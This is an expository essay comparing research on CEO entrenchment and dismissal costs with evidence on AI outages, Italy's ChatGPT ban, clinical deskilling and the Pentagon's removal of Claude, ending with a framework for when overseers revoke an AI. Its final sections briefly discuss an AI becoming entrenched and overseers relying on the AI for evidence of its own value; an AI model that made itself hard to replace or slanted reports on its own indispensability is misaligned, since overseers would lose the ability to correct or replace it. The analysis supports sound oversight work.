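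Taylor found that the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. Only a small part of this is a real cost to shareholders, such as severance pay, search fees and disruption. The rest, which Taylor calls entrenchment, reflects burdens that fall on directors but not shareholders, such as the stress of a search or the loss of a friend. If entrenchment disappeared and nothing else changed, shareholder value would rise by 3 percent.

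### Two dollar figures from one model

Taylor gave much larger figures in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication. He said boards behaved as if dismissing a chief executive cost about $1.3 billion, of which $300 million was a real cost and $1 billion was entrenchment.

The difference probably comes from company size. Remesal (2018), in *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?*, reports that Taylor's estimate amounts to 6 percent of a company's assets. That is $200 million for a company with assets of $3.3 billion, and $1.3 billion for one with about $22 billion. The lower figure would fit a typical company in Taylor's data, and the higher one would fit an average raised by a few very large companies. The percentage is therefore better for comparisons with other studies. Dividing it in the same proportions as in the interview gives a real cost of about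 1.4 percent of assets and entrenchment of about 4.6 percent.

Taylor estimated that without entrenchment, boards in the S&P 500 would dismiss 13 percent of their chief executives a year instead of 2 percent, but profitability would rise by only 0.5 percent. The gain would be small because boards already dismiss the very worst chief executives, so most of the extra dismissals would remove people who are merely below average. Bad chief executives would also still do some damage before boards recognized them, and companies would pay severance and suffer disruption more often. A board can therefore be badly wrong about the cost of replacing a chief executive without losing its shareholders much money.

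### Later estimates

Lyman, in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, applied a similar model to 3,627 listed North American firms, with data up to 2019. Lyman estimated the real cost from shifts in profitability around each change of chief executive. Remesal studied chief executives appointed by US firms between 1993 and 2013, and did not separate real costs from entrenchment.

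| | Dismissals a year | Cost that boards act on | Real cost to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 2% | about 6% of assets | about 1.4% of assets |
| Remesal | 1.2% | 3.4% of assets | no separate estimate |
| Lyman | 3% | 4.4% of assets | 0.7% of assets |

For the median firm, Remesal's figure comes to $64 million and Lyman's to about $98 million, of which $15 million is a real cost. In both Taylor's and Lyman's estimates, boards act as if replacing a chief executive costs several times the amount it takes out of profits.

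Remesal's lower figure comes partly from a different theory of why boards dismiss chief executives. In Taylor's and Lyman's models, boards do it to get someone better. In Remesal's, differences in ability play no part, and boards dismiss chief executives after bad results to give others a reason to avoid such results. Both theories imply a substantial cost, which is somewhat reassuring, but in both, that cost includes anything that makes boards reluctant to dismiss a chief executive.

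The same reluctance can also come from a real cost to shareholders. In *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, Nickerson (2013) modelled firms that outgrow their chief executive but keep the person to avoid a switching cost, estimated at 20 percent of the median firm's annual earnings. This cost lowers the median firm's value by 4.8 percent, about four times as much as a simpler estimate suggests, because firms spend years with chief executives who no longer suit them. If this is right, boards that seem to outsiders to wait too long may be acting sensibly.

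### Whether dismissals are really so rare

Taylor's and Lyman's figures would fall if boards remove more chief executives than researchers have counted. Taylor used newspaper reports to identify who had been forced out, but boards often let chief executives resign or retire instead of firing them. Jenter and Lewellen found that bad performance causes about twice as many departures as researchers usually count as dismissals. If about 10 percent of S&P 1500 firms change chief executive each year, as Celentano and Mello (2024) report, then bad performance causes departures at roughly 4 to 5.5 percent of firms a year. Kaplan and Minton (2006), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?*, report higher total turnover at large US companies in a somewhat earlier period, 14.9 percent including takeovers and bankruptcies.

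In the simplified example, raising the dismissal rate from 2 to 5 percent lowers the inferred cost by about a fifth. That would narrow the gap between the cost that boards act on and the real cost, but not close it. Some of these chief executives left of their own accord, so hidden dismissals can't explain the whole difference. Remesal avoided the problem by treating every departure as a possible dismissal and using the model to estimate how many really were. The estimate was 1.2 percent a year, which is lower than the usual count.

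Jenter and Lewellen also reject the assumption that a chief executive's ability stays constant. Departures depend on the most recent three or four years of results, and boards react about as strongly to new results after ten years as at the start. If ability were constant, boards should give old results as much weight as recent ones and react less to each new year as evidence accumulates. Ability, or the fit between the person and the company, may therefore change. It is unclear whether allowing for this would raise or lower the inferred cost. Boards would have less useful evidence about their current chief executive, which justifies caution, but a poor fit might also correct itself.

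### What else could hold a board back

The structural models assume that boards are well informed about how able chief executives are on average and how noisy profits are. If directors are mistaken, the estimated cost of dismissal includes the effect of their mistake. Suppose directors underestimate any successor's annual ROA by half a percentage point. Over eight years, about the average tenure of a chief executive in Lyman's data, the imagined loss adds up to 4 percent of assets before discounting. That is slightly more than the 3.7 percent that Lyman attributes to entrenchment.

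An honest mistake of half a point would be hard for a board to discover. Lyman's estimates show how slowly boards learn:

share of uncertainty remaining = 1 ÷ (1 + years × variance of ability ÷ variance of yearly luck)

Boards learn about a chief executive's ability slowly because the standard deviation of ability is 2.1 percentage points of return on assets, while that of yearly luck is 6.7. About two-thirds of the initial uncertainty about a chief executive remains after five years, and about 40 percent remains after 15. Slow learning gives boards a good reason to wait, but the model already accounts for this, so slow learning can't explain the excess cost.

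The excess does not show that directors believe their chief executive is indispensable either, because a dismissal also reflects badly on the people who made the appointment. In *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, directors discuss the chief executive's ability and then vote, and anyone who votes for dismissal and loses may suffer for it afterwards. A director who fears this may keep quiet even when sure that a successor would do better.

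If friendship with the chief executive were the main obstacle, boards with more independent directors should act as if replacement cost much less. Lyman found that this cost was only about 15 percent higher at the least independent boards. Remesal found a difference of 4 percent at big firms and the opposite pattern at small ones. The main obstacle could instead be something that independent directors share with their colleagues, such as a mistaken belief or a fear of public blame. But the comparison is weak evidence, because a formally independent director can still be the chief executive's friend.

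Some of the excess may also be a real cost. Lyman assumed that a dismissal disrupts the company as much as a retirement, and three-quarters of the departures in the data were voluntary. If dismissed chief executives take customers or senior staff with them, Lyman underestimated the real cost and overestimated entrenchment.

### How managers make themselves costly to replace

A chief executive can also increase what the company would lose without them. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, argue that managers invest too much of the company's money in things they can run better than anyone else. Their example is a railroad with spare cash. Its chief executive, the best person available to run railroads, can either upgrade the lines or pay a dividend.

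Suppose the railroad and its cash are worth $1,000 million under any chief executive. The upgrade costs $100 million and would bring in $90 million under the present chief executive, but only $60 million under the best replacement.

| | Value under the incumbent | Value under the replacement | Loss from replacing the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the dividend | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | none |
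| Upgrade the lines | $990 million | $960 million | $30 million |

The upgrade wastes $10 million, but it makes the chief executive worth $30 million more to the company than the replacement. The chief executive can then demand part of that $30 million as pay, perks or freedom to pursue favourite projects. Once the company has spent the money, the board is right to keep the incumbent, since a replacement would leave the company worse off.

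In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the value under each manager and the gap between them are

value = ability × income per unit of ability − cost of the investment

gap = (incumbent's ability − replacement's ability) × income per unit of ability

The income grows with the investment, but each further dollar adds less. Shareholders want to stop when another dollar of investment brings in exactly a dollar under the incumbent. Investing more would still widen the gap between the incumbent and a replacement, because the investment costs the same whoever runs the company. A manager who owns few shares therefore goes on investing.

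This works only if a successor can't easily undo the investment. Hiring more workers gives a chief executive little protection, because a successor can dismiss them, but building a specialised plant that would sell for a fraction of its cost gives a great deal. Chief executives can also protect themselves through personal promises. Valuable employees may accept low pay now because they trust the chief executive to promote them later, and some will leave if the chief executive does. Shleifer and Vishny point out that employees at any level can make themselves hard to replace, for example a secretary who keeps records that nobody else can follow.

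Their argument also implies that a rise in the share price after an executive's sudden death doesn't prove that the board should have dismissed the person. Suppose an executive's personal connections bring in contracts worth $50 million a year, and the executive takes $40 million of that in pay and perks, leaving $10 million for shareholders. If the executive dies and the firm keeps contracts worth $30 million, shareholders gain $20 million a year. If the board instead dismisses the executive, and the executive takes all the contracts to a rival, shareholders lose $10 million a year.

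Pay alone probably doesn't explain many of those rises, because the typical successor in Jenter, Matveyev and Roth's study of sudden deaths earned about as much as the predecessor. Perks and wasteful projects are harder to observe than pay. Shleifer and Vishny concede that it would be extremely difficult to disprove the simpler explanation that managers invest in the businesses they enjoy running, with no thought of protecting themselves.

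If they are right, a board could measure the loss perfectly and still not know how dependent the company had to be on one person. The railroad's $30 million loss is real and would be included in a study of deaths, but the company would have avoided it by paying the dividend. Boards can limit such investments by rationing money for new projects or by choosing a chief executive whose own ambitions suit the shareholders.

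### Comparing belief with measurement

Directors attribute 40 percent of performance to their chief executive, but a CEO effect of 13 percent does not show that they exaggerate threefold. The CEO effect measures how much of the variation in performance is due to differences between chief executives, so it would be zero if all chief executives were equally good, even if each deserved 40 percent of the credit. Neither figure measures what a company would lose under a successor. In Lyman's estimates, chief executives account for only 2.9 percent of the variation in profitability, yet one who is a standard deviation better than average adds $46.6 million a year at the median firm.

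Costs as a percentage of assets are easier to compare. Losses after deaths are in points of ROA, and adding them up over the years gives a percentage of assets. Sauvagnat and Schivardi's Italian results give two such totals:

| | Percentage of assets |
|---|---|
| Cost that boards of listed firms act on | 3.4 to 6 |
| Real cost of a change at listed firms, estimated from profits | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| Loss over four years after an Italian executive's death, with few candidates nearby | about 7 |
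| Loss over four years after an Italian executive's death, with many candidates nearby | about 0.4 |

The comparison is rough because the Italian firms were small and private, many of the executives who died were not in charge, and a death leaves no time to prepare. The Italian totals also include any difference in ability between the executive and the successor, which the first two rows leave out. Even so, the table suggests that boards' fears about the cost of replacing a chief executive would be roughly right for a firm with no candidates and greatly exaggerated for one with plenty.

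Share prices after sudden executive deaths at listed US firms support the view that many boards are too reluctant to dismiss people. The average loss in share value was indistinguishable from zero, and many prices rose. Such rises should be rare if boards promptly dismiss anyone the firm would be better off without, so they suggest that some boards keep executives too long. Some of the rises could instead be due to chance, or to the firm keeping contracts that the executive would have taken along if dismissed.

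The average doesn't show that boards are wrong to fear losing a particular chief executive, because some firms lost a great deal when theirs died. The first share-price reaction helped to predict which firms' profits would later fall. If investors could tell within days which deaths would do harm, directors may be able to tell in advance, and their strongest fears may be accurate. The harm to firms while a chief executive is in hospital is weaker support for the boards, since that harm comes from having nobody in charge, and a board that plans a dismissal can avoid most of it.

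Directors' statements are even harder to use as evidence, since a company may lose little by replacing a chief executive whom few people could match. Even the British directors who offered less pay than they thought best, and saw no harm from it, were wrong about pay, not about the cost of losing their chief executive.

There is fairly good evidence that boards act as if replacing a chief executive costs more than it does, but weaker evidence that directors actually overestimate the cost. Nobody has tested this directly by asking directors what they expect to lose and checking their answers after the chief executive has gone.

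### Whether protection attracts better people

Shareholders may have a good reason to tolerate some of this reluctance. In a blog post about the paper, Taylor points out that entrenchment hurts shareholders once they want to dismiss a chief executive, but that offering it may still benefit them. A friendly board may help to attract someone talented who would refuse a riskier job. The 3 percent gain from ending entrenchment excludes this benefit, because it is calculated as if the same people would still apply.

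Dismissal damages a chief executive's career. Taylor told Knowledge at Wharton that when dismissed chief executives go on to run another company, the new company is 90 percent smaller and pays them much less. If boards dismissed 13 percent of chief executives a year, fewer people might want the job, and those who took it might avoid worthwhile risks.

But a company can offer protection without keeping a bad chief executive. Generous severance pay compensates chief executives for the risk of dismissal and still lets the board replace them. Shleifer and Vishny add that it may discourage managers from making themselves irreplaceable, since they have less to fear from losing the job.

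In Lyman's model, ending entrenchment would reduce average pay by 9.1 percent, although one might expect chief executives to accept lower pay in return for job security. Entrenchment raises pay because a board that is reluctant to dismiss anyone has to rely more on performance pay to motivate its chief executive. The extra pay comes to about $907,000 a year for the most able fifth of chief executives and $45,000 for the least able fifth, so it might attract talent, but at the shareholders' expense. The model can't show whether it does, because its pool of candidates is fixed.

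Fisman and colleagues found evidence that boards can make better decisions about dismissal when shareholders have less power over them. Shareholders may demand a dismissal after a run of bad luck, and a protected board can refuse, so a low dismissal rate is not always a sign of bad governance. The same protection can also allow a board to keep a poor chief executive.

Even if a promise of job security attracts talented chief executives, it doesn't make them harder to replace. A board may keep the promise while knowing that the deputy would do just as well.

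### Where the gap is most likely

The largest companies seem to dismiss about as many chief executives as their shareholders would want. In the larger half of the S&P 500, Taylor's estimate of entrenchment was close to zero, perhaps because directors there are more prominent and care more about their reputations. The estimate was also lower after 1990 than before. Directors of these companies still say that their chief executives are very hard to match, although *Should more CEOs be fired* (Bloxham, 2011) reports Taylor's finding that chief executives' performance differs less from their peers' at larger companies. Robert Benmosche, then head of the insurer AIG, denied that his departure would be a setback: "This company is here not just because of me." Directors of the largest companies may therefore exaggerate how hard a chief executive is to replace more in their statements than in their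 decisions.

The evidence that boards overestimate the cost of replacement is weakest for small firms and startups with nobody ready to take over, because their measured losses are large. Remesal attributes the cost of replacement at small listed firms to causes other than entrenchment, such as a lack of suitable substitutes. Family firms are harder to judge. Hamilton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Family CEOs, Turnover, and Firm Performance*, found that relatives who take over as chief executive stay longer and are almost never forced out. The owners may believe that nobody else could do the job, or they may just want a relative to do it.

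Boards are most likely to overestimate the cost of replacing a chief executive at established listed companies below the very largest, where the chief executive is old and long-serving and capable successors are available. Taylor found entrenchment in the smaller half of the S&P 500, and share prices tended to rise when old, long-serving chief executives died suddenly. However, the two findings come from companies of very different sizes, since most of those in the study of deaths were far too small for the S&P 500.

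Long-serving chief executives are also less secure than they seem. The yearly rate of dismissal, as usually counted, falls from 4.6 percent in the second year of tenure to 1.0 percent after 17 years or more. Jenter and Lewellen attribute much of that decline to a rule that classes most departures at retirement age as voluntary. By their measure, the yearly rate of departures caused by bad performance falls only from 7.0 to 5.3 percent. So many boards do remove long-serving chief executives who perform badly, and the gap probably comes from a minority that keep one for far too long.

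## What interruptions and withdrawals of AI systems have cost

Economists have used the deaths and hospital stays of chief executives to study what firms lose without them. AI systems can also become unavailable suddenly, when a service breaks down or a government blocks it. Researchers have measured the effects on people who relied on these systems, and have tested how well people work without AI once they are used to it.

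In all of this research, AI was a tool that investors, programmers and doctors consulted. They made the decisions themselves and went on making them when it was gone. None of the studies measures the effect of removing an AI that has an executive's authority in an organisation. That could do more harm or less, depending on whether a capable deputy is ready and authorised to take over. The studies also didn't follow organisations that permanently replaced one AI system with another, so what they measure is closer to the effect of an absence than of a replacement.

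| What stopped | For how long | Whether users expected it | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, during outages in 2023 and 2024 | Minutes to hours | No | Other chatbots, or their usual sources |
| ChatGPT in Italy, in spring 2023 | Four weeks | No | An AI tool for completing code, or software that hid their location |
| AI that detects growths in the bowel, at four Polish clinics in 2021–2022 | Certain days | Yes, the AI was regularly off | Their own eyes |

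### A few hours without ChatGPT

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied outages of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to find out whether investors relied on it. Eight major outages happened while US stock exchanges were open between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. In *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article for the researchers' university, Chong reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent of its average level during the outages.

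The fall began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news and for those whose shares belonged to institutions that trade often. Still, 10 percent is a surprisingly large effect for a chatbot that was less than a year old. There were only eight outages, so one or two quiet afternoons could account for part of it.

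A larger study, Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), looked only at small investors. It compared trading in 2,340 US shares during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times of day on the previous five trading days. The volume of small investors' trades fell by 5.6 percent and the number of trades by 6.3 percent. Some investors probably switched to another AI tool, in which case the fall would have been larger if no AI had been available.

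These figures show that people were using ChatGPT, but not that they were worse off without it. Someone who waits until the afternoon to trade may lose nothing, but the delay still adds to the measured drop in trading during the outage. In He's data, share prices also moved 9 percent less during outages, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed slightly. The study's explanation is that ChatGPT gives many people similar answers, so they trade in the same direction and overreact together.

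Cheng and colleagues also found that prices moved less, but they think this was because well-informed investors traded less. Their evidence suggests that in the long run, AI use helps share prices reflect what is known about a company. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* likewise reports that prices took longer to absorb information during outages. So researchers disagree about whether the market lost anything, even with plenty of data on the same kind of interruption.

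Interruptions seem to have become much more common since then. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the monitoring company Ookla counted the days on which users of four major AI apps reported more than ten times the usual number of problems. There were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Anthropic's Claude. Claude had almost no reported problems in early 2025, so growth in its use could have pushed some later days over the threshold even if it did not break down more often.

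### Italian programmers during the ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ruled that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy the same day. It restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found no press article that had warned of the ban. During the ban, people widely expected the service to return, but nobody knew when. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, said he hoped it would be soon, because otherwise Italy would "have a gap compared to all other European countries".

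Economists could measure the effect on programmers because many work in public on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) gave the first estimate within weeks. It reported that Italian programmers published about 50 percent fewer releases, which are finished versions of software, for two business days. However, total activity on GitHub did not change significantly among users who belonged to an organisation.

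The two economists later replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They checked whether each person had done any productive work on GitHub on a given day, such as submitting code or reviewing someone else's. The ban had no detectable overall effect on this, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 4 percent. However, Italian users resolved fewer reported bugs and requests. The chance that someone resolved one on a given day, usually only about 1.4 percent, fell by roughly a third.

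Less experienced users did more without ChatGPT. For two business days they were about 10 percent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on answers they couldn't tell were wrong, or that ChatGPT had distracted them. They cite a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect.

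Programming work may take weeks to plan, write and test, so a few days is a short time in which to judge it. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ban on ChatGPT to four weeks after it. During the ban, Italian users' output, counted as new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 percent relative to users in the other two countries, with a margin of error from about 2 to 10 percent. Over 20 working days, that is about 1.3 days' work. Output returned to its earlier level once ChatGPT was back.

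The loss showed no steady trend as the ban went on. It was 7.9 percent in the first week, 2.9 percent in the second, 0.7 percent in the third, and 7.4 percent in the fourth. The figures for the second and third weeks are indistinguishable from zero. The fourth week included Liberation Day, which fell on a Tuesday and is a public holiday in Italy but not in France. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for the number of working days, but not for people who also took the Monday off.

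The two studies contradict each other about beginners. In the longer one, the newest quarter of users produced 15.2 percent less during the ban, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Both studies measure experience by the age of a person's GitHub account, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the contradiction. The longer study is the better guide to how much output programmers as a whole lost during four weeks without ChatGPT, but it remains unclear which programmers produced less.

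An average of 6.4 percent can also hide much larger losses, because it includes people who never used ChatGPT and people who got round the ban:

average loss = share of people who really lost ChatGPT × average loss for each of them

If 40 percent of the programmers really lost it and the others were unaffected, each of those 40 percent produced 16 percent less.

People in Italy could easily get round the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes users appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for VPNs in Italy jumped within days. Bonabi and colleagues' argument that VPNs hardly affected their result is therefore weak. It relies on a similar estimate from the first week alone, when they say few people would have had a VPN, but the searches jumped in that same week.

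GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, also remained available. If programmers had switched to it, they should have lost less on projects in programming languages that Copilot supports. The loss was 5.2 percent in those languages and 8.5 percent in others. Bonabi and colleagues treat the two figures as similar, and the difference could easily be chance, but it is consistent with switching. The two teams disagree about whether other chatbots were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard was still accessible, but Bard did not launch in the European Union until July 2023.

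These results are now out of date. ChatGPT was then a chatbot that programmers consulted while writing their own code, and Copilot could only complete blocks of code until a conversational version came out in December 2023. Someone who hands a whole task to an AI system may lose much more when the system becomes unavailable.

### What the ban did to share prices

Investors seemed to think the ban was far more costly. Bertomeu and colleagues classified listed Italian firms by how much of their employees' work ChatGPT could do or assist with, and compared them with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. Over the four weeks of the ban, Italian firms with more of this work lost about 9 percent of their value relative to those with less. Small and young firms lost the most. Shares in Expert.AI, an Italian company that sells AI software, fell about 8 percent on the day the ban was announced.

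Four weeks without a chatbot can't have cost a firm 9 percent of its value. At a firm worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a whole month's profit would justify a fall of only 0.6 percent. A 9 percent fall is equivalent to losing 16 months' profit.

The timing of the fall doesn't fit the cost of losing ChatGPT for a few weeks either. In a simpler comparison, shares in two highly exposed sectors fell 1.5 percent behind those in the least exposed sectors in the first three days, and were 5.5 percent behind by the end of the ban. Most of the gap therefore opened after investors had begun to expect ChatGPT's return, and it didn't close in the two months after the service came back. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban damaged confidence in the future of exposed firms in Italy, perhaps because investors feared more regulation. If so, most of the fall reflects a lasting threat to AI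 use and has little to do with the four weeks without ChatGPT.

Other news may also have contributed, since the ban lasted much longer than the few days over which studies of sudden deaths measure abnormal returns. Bertomeu and colleagues found no similar pattern after an earlier piece of bad news about Italy's economy, so general worries about the country are a less likely explanation. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly during the ban.

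There is better evidence that the ban harmed the work of financial analysts, who forecast companies' profits. In the published version of the research, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), Bertomeu and colleagues compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who followed the same Italian companies. Those in Italy published fewer forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The decline was steeper among analysts whose earlier reports looked as if AI had helped to write them. Both groups followed the same companies, so trouble at those companies can't easily explain the difference. Italian analysts may also have found the ban harder to evade than independent programmers did, because many employers prohibit VPNs on their networks.

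### Doctors who had grown used to AI

An interruption can leave people worse off than if they had never had AI, because they may lose skills or habits while they rely on it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss at four clinics in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

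The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before clinics introduced it and in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average. Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

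If the clinics' use of AI caused the decline, it also made the AI more costly to remove:

loss from removing AI = benefit when it was introduced + skill lost since then

Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If these doctors had gained as much and kept reaching that level with AI, switching it off would have lowered their detection rate by 14.1 points, the 8.1 they had gained plus the 6.0 by which their unaided rate had fallen. A clinic that compared doctors with and without AI at that stage would find a large benefit, but more than two-fifths of it would only make up for skill that the AI had eroded.

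But the study is weak evidence that AI caused the decline. It didn't include clinics that never introduced AI for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed between autumn and winter. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, although adjusting for age and sex did not remove the decline. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill in this way. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, mentions a trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

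If AI did cause the decline, it is more likely that doctors paid less attention than that they forgot in three months what they had practised for decades. Scientific American reports that the researchers think constant use of such tools can make doctors less motivated and focused. Doctors who knew the AI would soon be back on had little reason to change their habits, whereas a permanent withdrawal might restore their attention quite quickly. The study therefore can't show how long the loss would last if a clinic gave up AI altogether.

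The danger is probably greater for people who never acquired the skill. Bonabi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2024) in which people who had learned with a chatbot did significantly worse on a later test without it than people who had learned without one. But the danger may depend on how people learn. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained conventionally.

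### Programmers who refuse to work without AI

Some programmers are now unwilling to give up AI even for an experiment. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20 percent slower, using data from February to June 2025. In August 2025 it began a new experiment with more programmers and newer tools. Significantly more programmers declined to take part than in the earlier study because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the results were no longer a reliable measure of how much AI was helping.

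These refusals are evidence that the programmers consider AI indispensable. They don't show that the programmers would get much less done without it, since people may also refuse because they find the work more tedious that way. METR still thinks that leaving out those who refuse probably makes the measured benefit of AI too small, which would happen if those who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse.

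Experiments that need volunteers will reveal less and less about the people who depend most on AI. Outages and bans affect those people whether or not they would volunteer.

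## How errors about indispensability affect the decision to revoke an AI

The people who oversee an AI system should revoke it when the harm they expect from leaving it in place is greater than the loss from removing it:

revoke if expected harm > loss

Expected harm is the probability that something goes wrong multiplied by the damage it would do. The formula includes only harm that revocation would prevent, so it excludes any danger the replacement would also bring. The loss has the same components as for a chief executive, with the price of the AI in place of pay.

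### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose an AI system does a company's purchasing. Removing it would cost the company $100,000 a year, but its overseers believe the figure is $300,000.

| Expected harm per year | Right decision | What the overseers do | Cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Keep | Keep | none |
| $150,000 | Revoke | Keep | $50,000 |
| $250,000 | Revoke | Keep | $150,000 |
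| $350,000 | Revoke | Revoke | none |

The overseers wrongly keep the AI whenever the expected harm is between $100,000 and $300,000. If they fear a single order that would cost $10 million, they should revoke the AI once the yearly probability of that order passes 1 percent, but they wait until it passes 3 percent.

Large errors are disproportionately expensive. If the expected harm is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $400,000, these overseers decide wrongly half the time, and each wrong decision costs $100,000 on average. If they had believed the loss was $200,000, they would decide wrongly a quarter of the time, at an average of $50,000 per wrong decision. Halving the error cuts its expected cost by three-quarters, so even a rough measurement of the loss is valuable.

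Overseers can also underestimate how much they depend on an AI. If they believe the loss from revoking it is only $20,000 a year, they will revoke it whenever the expected harm is above that, and lose up to $80,000 a year. They may then find that the work can't go on without the AI and bring it back, so they pay for the change twice and still face the original danger.

Users' impressions are a poor guide to which error is more likely. Fortune reported that the programmers in METR's early-2025 study expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, "preference inversion", in which people prefer to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it adequately themselves, and discount or deny that they have lost anything. The term excludes people who knowingly give up a skill because the AI is better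 at it. Preference inversion is a theoretical prediction, but it gives overseers a reason not to rely on staff's assurances that they could manage without the AI.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The US Department of Defense revoked an AI in 2026. It had been using Anthropic's Claude to summarise intelligence on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and in February the government decided to stop using the company's products. Officials objected to these conditions, not to anything Claude had done.

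President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but, PBS reported, gave the Pentagon six months to phase out technology already embedded in military platforms. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) describes a memo that let units apply for more time, but only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists".

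Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains why an immediate stop would have been difficult. Installing another model takes minutes, but any replacement first has to pass security reviews. Until shortly before the decision, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the classified networks. Staff also had to rebuild the routines they had created around it.

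*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. The Pentagon finished more than a month after its deadline. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) says that nobody had explained the delay, but *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that draws on the BBC, attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude.

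The six months and the exemptions suggest that officials recognised the dependence, even if they underestimated how long it would take to end. But nobody has published a measurement of the loss caused by the change, so it isn't clear how large it was.

### What carries over from chief executives

The harm done by revoking an AI depends as much on its replacement as on the AI itself. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, told reporters that it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. Like a company with no deputy chief executive, his department had no ready replacement. Once it had approved models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, it had much less to lose by removing Claude, even though Claude was no worse than before.

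The average loss from revoking an AI can hide extreme cases, as the average effect of chief executives' sudden deaths does. Suppose an organisation has 100 units, of which 95 would lose nothing without the AI and five would each lose $2 million. The average loss is $100,000, but no unit would lose that amount. According to Scientific American, the Pentagon staff most exposed to the change were those who had built the most customised workflows. Exemptions are a sensible way to handle such differences, provided that units can't get one just by exaggerating how much they need the AI. The Pentagon's memo required anyone applying for an exemption to submit a plan for reducing the risks.

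Like a chief executive, an AI system can become harder to replace the longer it stays. This can happen unintentionally, because staff adapt their files, instructions and habits to the system. Its supplier has a strong incentive to encourage this.

A board gets much of its information about the company from the chief executive, and the overseers of an AI may be in a worse position. If they use the AI to write their performance reports, or ask it what would happen if they removed it, they are relying on it for evidence of its own value. Even an honest answer could be wrong, because the AI may know little about how well the staff would cope without it.

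People who favour removal may be no more impartial. Michael said that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, but he had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports that Sankar, the technology chief of the software company Palantir, said the replacement had no operational impact. Palantir's software lets customers switch between models, which Sankar says has driven the company's commercial growth.

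An unnamed official told Vincent that Claude, on a home computer, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on the government systems, where users could not build AI agents or connect the AI to their email, so the difference is weak evidence of a large loss from revoking Claude. None of these remarks compares the same work under Claude and under its replacement.

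### What is different about an AI

A chief executive usually runs one company, but thousands of organisations may depend on the same AI model. An organisation that stops using the model on its own can hire people or switch to another supplier. If all of them have to stop on the same day, they will compete for the same replacements, and other suppliers may not have enough computing capacity. The total loss could then be much larger than an estimate scaled up from a single organisation.

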